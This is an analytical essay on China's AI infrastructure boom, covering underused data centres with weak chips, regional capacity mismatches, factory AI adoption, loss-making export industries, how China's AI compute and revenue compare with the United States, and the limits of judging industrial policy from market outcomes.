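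### A surplus of weak chips and a shortage of strong ones

In 2024, local governments and their companies put 458 AI computing projects out to tender, according to 虎嗅. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. By June 2026, China had more than 500 AI centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. Meanwhile, Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no chips in the company's cloud were idle.

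Both conditions can exist at once because chips are not interchangeable. Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow chips or connections hold up the rest. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025) estimates that training a large general-purpose model takes a high-end cluster of 10,000 chips. Ten centres in different cities, each with 1,000 weaker chips, have the same total number but cannot do this job.

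Software makes switching harder still. Developers have written most of their programs for chips from Nvidia or, increasingly, Huawei's Ascend line. Moving a model to a lesser-known brand takes engineers and time, and the model may run badly afterwards. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips are full, while most of those with smaller brands are idle. Some high-end processors still sell for 70 percent of their original price after five years.

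The Academy considers the smaller centres still adequate for running finished models and adapting smaller models, which is what most factories need. But a centre must also offer software, maintenance and technical help. Guo compares many operators to property developers who put up a building and wait for tenants.

Location adds to the mismatch.

| Region | Share of AI computing capacity, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
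|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

The west's share of data-centre capacity is about three times its share of demand. Distance matters little when a company trains a model over several weeks, but a signal from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for a self-driving car. Ulanqab counts as part of the west but has few such problems because it is close to Beijing.

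The targets used to judge local officials also encourage them to build the wrong kind of data centre. 虎嗅 describes targets for investment, racks and petaflops, whereas companies care about hours of use and the cost of each answer. A mayor can meet all three targets by filling a data centre with weak chips. At one park in the west, a new hall designed for 100,000 Chinese chips had filled less than 20 percent of its racks.

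Chip supply is a harder problem for officials. 虎嗅 estimates that the country's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for Chinese-made ones exceeds 4.2 million. Export controls limit purchases from abroad, so Chinese technology companies are renting capacity overseas. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecasts that these leases will double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. Some of the demand that local governments had hoped to attract has therefore gone to Malaysia and its neighbours.

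### AI in the factory

Li Lecheng's official figure for AI use in factories, over 30 percent at the end of 2025, covers "large" industrial companies. In Chinese statistics, this usually means companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan, which includes many medium-sized manufacturers but leaves out small workshops. Like the AI Plus targets, the figure leaves open what counts as using AI.

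The industry ministry reported in 2025 that about 230 "excellence-level" smart factories had raised production efficiency by 22 percent on average and halved the share of defective products. These factories cover more than 80 percent of manufacturing sectors, including many traditional ones. But officials chose them because they had done well, and the improvements come from automation and better management as well as AI. The results, like China Telecom's report of a 20 percent productivity gain at the Suzhou textile mill, suggest what a strong manufacturer can achieve, and an average factory would probably gain less.

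Research on listed companies is more independent, though it measures computing rather than AI alone. Yin, Fan and Niu (2026), in *缓解“内卷式”降价竞争*, studied companies on the mainland stock exchanges from 2013 to 2023 and found that those that deployed more computing power had higher mark-ups of price over cost. The economists link this to a larger share of technical staff, more innovation and the retirement of outdated capacity. Smaller companies and technological leaders gained most.

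If the effect is real, computing could help a textile mill escape a price war by letting it make cloth that its competitors cannot. It would help less if every mill bought the same system, since they would all have the same lower costs and better cloth. The effect may also reflect selection, because well-managed companies may both invest in computing and charge higher prices. The data also end just as today's language models were becoming available.

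### Market share without profit

China's export industries have had a similar building boom, and some now dominate their world markets. The figures below come from the International Energy Agency, China's customs agency and steel association, and company accounts, and are for 2024 unless another year is given.

| Industry | Position in the world market | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Over 70% of world production | BYD earned 40.3 billion yuan; Nio lost 22.4 billion |
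| Solar panels | Over 80% of capacity at every stage of production (2022) | Four of the five largest panel makers lost money; Longi lost 8.6 billion yuan |
| Steel | Over half of world output; exports of 110.7 million tonnes, the most since 2015 | Profits at large mills fell by half, to about 0.7% of sales |

Electric cars are the most mixed case. BYD and Li Auto made money in 2024, while Nio, XPeng and Leapmotor did not. A young company may accept losses while it builds sales, as Tesla did for years. Solar losses are harder to explain this way, because Longi had been highly profitable only a year earlier. Steelmaking is a traditional industry with little prospect of rapid growth. Mills exported more partly because the property slump had reduced demand at home.

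A company can rationally keep selling at a loss once it has built a factory. Suppose a solar manufacturer makes 1 million panels a year. Materials, wages and power cost 600 yuan per panel, and the company owes 100 million yuan a year on its loans whether it produces or not. If the market price is 650 yuan, the company loses 50 million yuan a year by producing, half of what it would lose by stopping.

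- If it produces: 1 million × (650 − 600) − 100 million = a loss of 50 million yuan
- If it stops: a loss of 100 million yuan

The Chinese manufacturer therefore keeps producing. A European competitor whose materials, wages and power cost 700 yuan per panel loses more money with each panel it sells, so it closes. The Chinese manufacturer's share of the world market rises even though it has never made a profit at this price.

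Normally, the Chinese company would eventually run out of cash and close too. But if local governments and banks keep many such factories open, the price stays at 650 yuan and even efficient factories struggle. Foreign buyers get cheap panels, while Chinese shareholders, banks and taxpayers bear the losses.

### Chinese and American AI

The strongest public AI models in late 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium Group study, rates China as equal to the G7 countries and their partners in models, ahead in energy, critical raw materials and connected devices, and behind in chips, cloud computing and applications.

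China is further behind in computing power and revenue than in the quality of its models.

| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world computing power, end of 2025 | 68.9% | 14.5% | 21% |
| Data-centre power capacity, end of 2025 | 52 GW | 28 GW | 54% |
| Investment in AI infrastructure, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 17% |
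| Annual revenue rate from AI models, 2026 | Over $100 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $10.7 billion (seven developers) | About 10% |

Guo gives the shares of computing power. The power capacities are International Energy Agency figures reported in Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers as Infrastructure Gap Widens* (2026). The last two rows are Rhodium Group figures reported in 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

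China has over half as much data-centre power as the United States but only about a fifth of the computing power. Weaker chips are a likely reason, since they do fewer calculations with the same electricity. China also has many older centres that store data and run websites. But the estimates are uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues, who tracked more than 1,000 sites, put China's capacity at just over 24 gigawatts, while the official count of 15.56 million standard racks implies about 39.

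The International Energy Agency expects data-centre capacity to reach 67 gigawatts in China and 100 gigawatts in the United States by 2030. China's capacity would rise from just over half of the US level to two-thirds, but the gap would widen from 24 to 33 gigawatts.

A lack of money and chips also limits what Chinese companies can develop. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," according to Stan. Chinese developers have had to get more out of less computing power, which helps explain why their models are cheap to run.

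Low prices also make the revenue gap look larger than the gap in use. Most leading Chinese models charge between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, against $2 to $4 for the top Claude models, according to 虎嗅网. A Chinese developer charging $0.50 a task has to sell six tasks to earn as much as an American one earns from a single $3 task. Many users pay nothing. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Goldman Sachs notes that Chinese companies and consumers rarely pay for software of any kind.

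Some Chinese AI developers are growing very quickly from a low base. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Investors expect much more growth, valuing Zhipu at about 46 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. These valuations depend on that growth and could fall quickly.

Some American companies use Chinese AI models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two congressional committees published on 20 November. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and finds that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs regard this use as a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract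 work.

This is good evidence of competitiveness, because these companies could have chosen American models and no Chinese official could tell them what to buy. However, it brings in little money, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers usually owes the developer nothing. Chinese solar manufacturers can also earn little from products used around the world. But a factory can lose money on each panel, while developers do not lose money on each download because another copy of a model costs almost nothing to produce.

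### Strong industries and their cost

Supporters of China's industrial policy can point to industries that hardly existed 25 years ago and now supply the world. They argue that by accepting early losses, China gained scale, skilled workers and supplier networks that other countries find hard to copy. Cheap solar panels and electric cars also cut pollution in the countries that import them, a benefit not counted in Chinese companies' accounts.

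The same argument applies to AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, argues that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other. Free models let factories, warehouses and robot makers use AI cheaply, and using it produces data that can improve the next models. On this view, low revenue from models matters less because China will earn its return by making better goods. The prediction is plausible but depends on factories sharing their data and using AI for more than office work.

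Critics point first to waste. Idle chips lose value every year, while an empty factory may have another use. The IMF economists estimate that industrial policy lowers productivity by about 1.2 percent, which suggests substantial losses across the economy.

A second problem is deflation, a general fall in prices. Factory prices in China were lower than a year earlier in every month from October 2022 to the end of 2025. Falling prices reduce profits, so companies hold down wages and put off investment, and households then spend less. Weak demand from the property slump would have lowered prices anyway, but subsidised factories that keep producing make the fall deeper.

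The third is conflict with other countries. China's surplus in goods trade reached about $1.2 trillion in 2025. In 2024, the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent, and the European Union added duties of up to 35.3 percent after a subsidy investigation. Each new tariff makes the output from China's extra capacity harder to sell, and exporters may redirect their goods to countries whose textile and steel producers then ask for protection.

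The balance probably differs by industry. The case for past support is strongest in electric cars, where China has at least some profitable leaders and a product that consumers want. It is weaker in steel, where exports rose while profits fell. On weak AI chips in remote data centres, the critics are more convincing so far, because there has been no profit and little use to justify the cost.

### Why market results cannot identify the cause

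China's success in an industry does not prove that policy produced it. The country also has a huge home market, many engineers, cheap electricity and fierce private competition. An electric-car maker could have benefited from all of these without a subsidy. Governments also like to support industries that are already growing, which creates selection bias.

Looking only at successful industries also makes it harder to judge whether state support works. China spent decades trying to build strong makers of petrol cars, partly by requiring foreign companies to form joint ventures, but Chinese brands became serious competitors abroad mainly after the move to electric cars. Someone who studied only electric cars would conclude that support works, but might conclude the opposite from petrol cars alone.

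Failure is also hard to interpret. A data centre may stand idle because officials chose badly, or because American export controls kept its operator from buying the chips it needed. Solar companies' losses could be the result of subsidies, but private investors also invested heavily in the industry when prices were high. Booms often end with too many factories even without government help.

Policy can also create the need for the state funding it later provides. ChinaTalk reports that funds raised in dollars fell from nearly 14 percent of Chinese venture capital fundraising in 2021 to barely 1 percent by early 2025, and that new rules on asset management and the campaign against the platforms cut off other private money. State funds then became more important to start-ups. A chip company that succeeded with state money might have found private backers under different policies.

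These influences are hard to separate even in one city, such as Ulanqab. Its climate and location attracted companies before 2022, when the government launched its programme to move computing west and made the area one of eight national hubs. Growth since then reflects that decision, the AI boom and the city's natural advantages. A fairer test would compare hub cities with other cold, windy places that are just as close to a large market but did not become hubs. If those places filled their data centres just as quickly, the programme would explain little of Ulanqab's growth.
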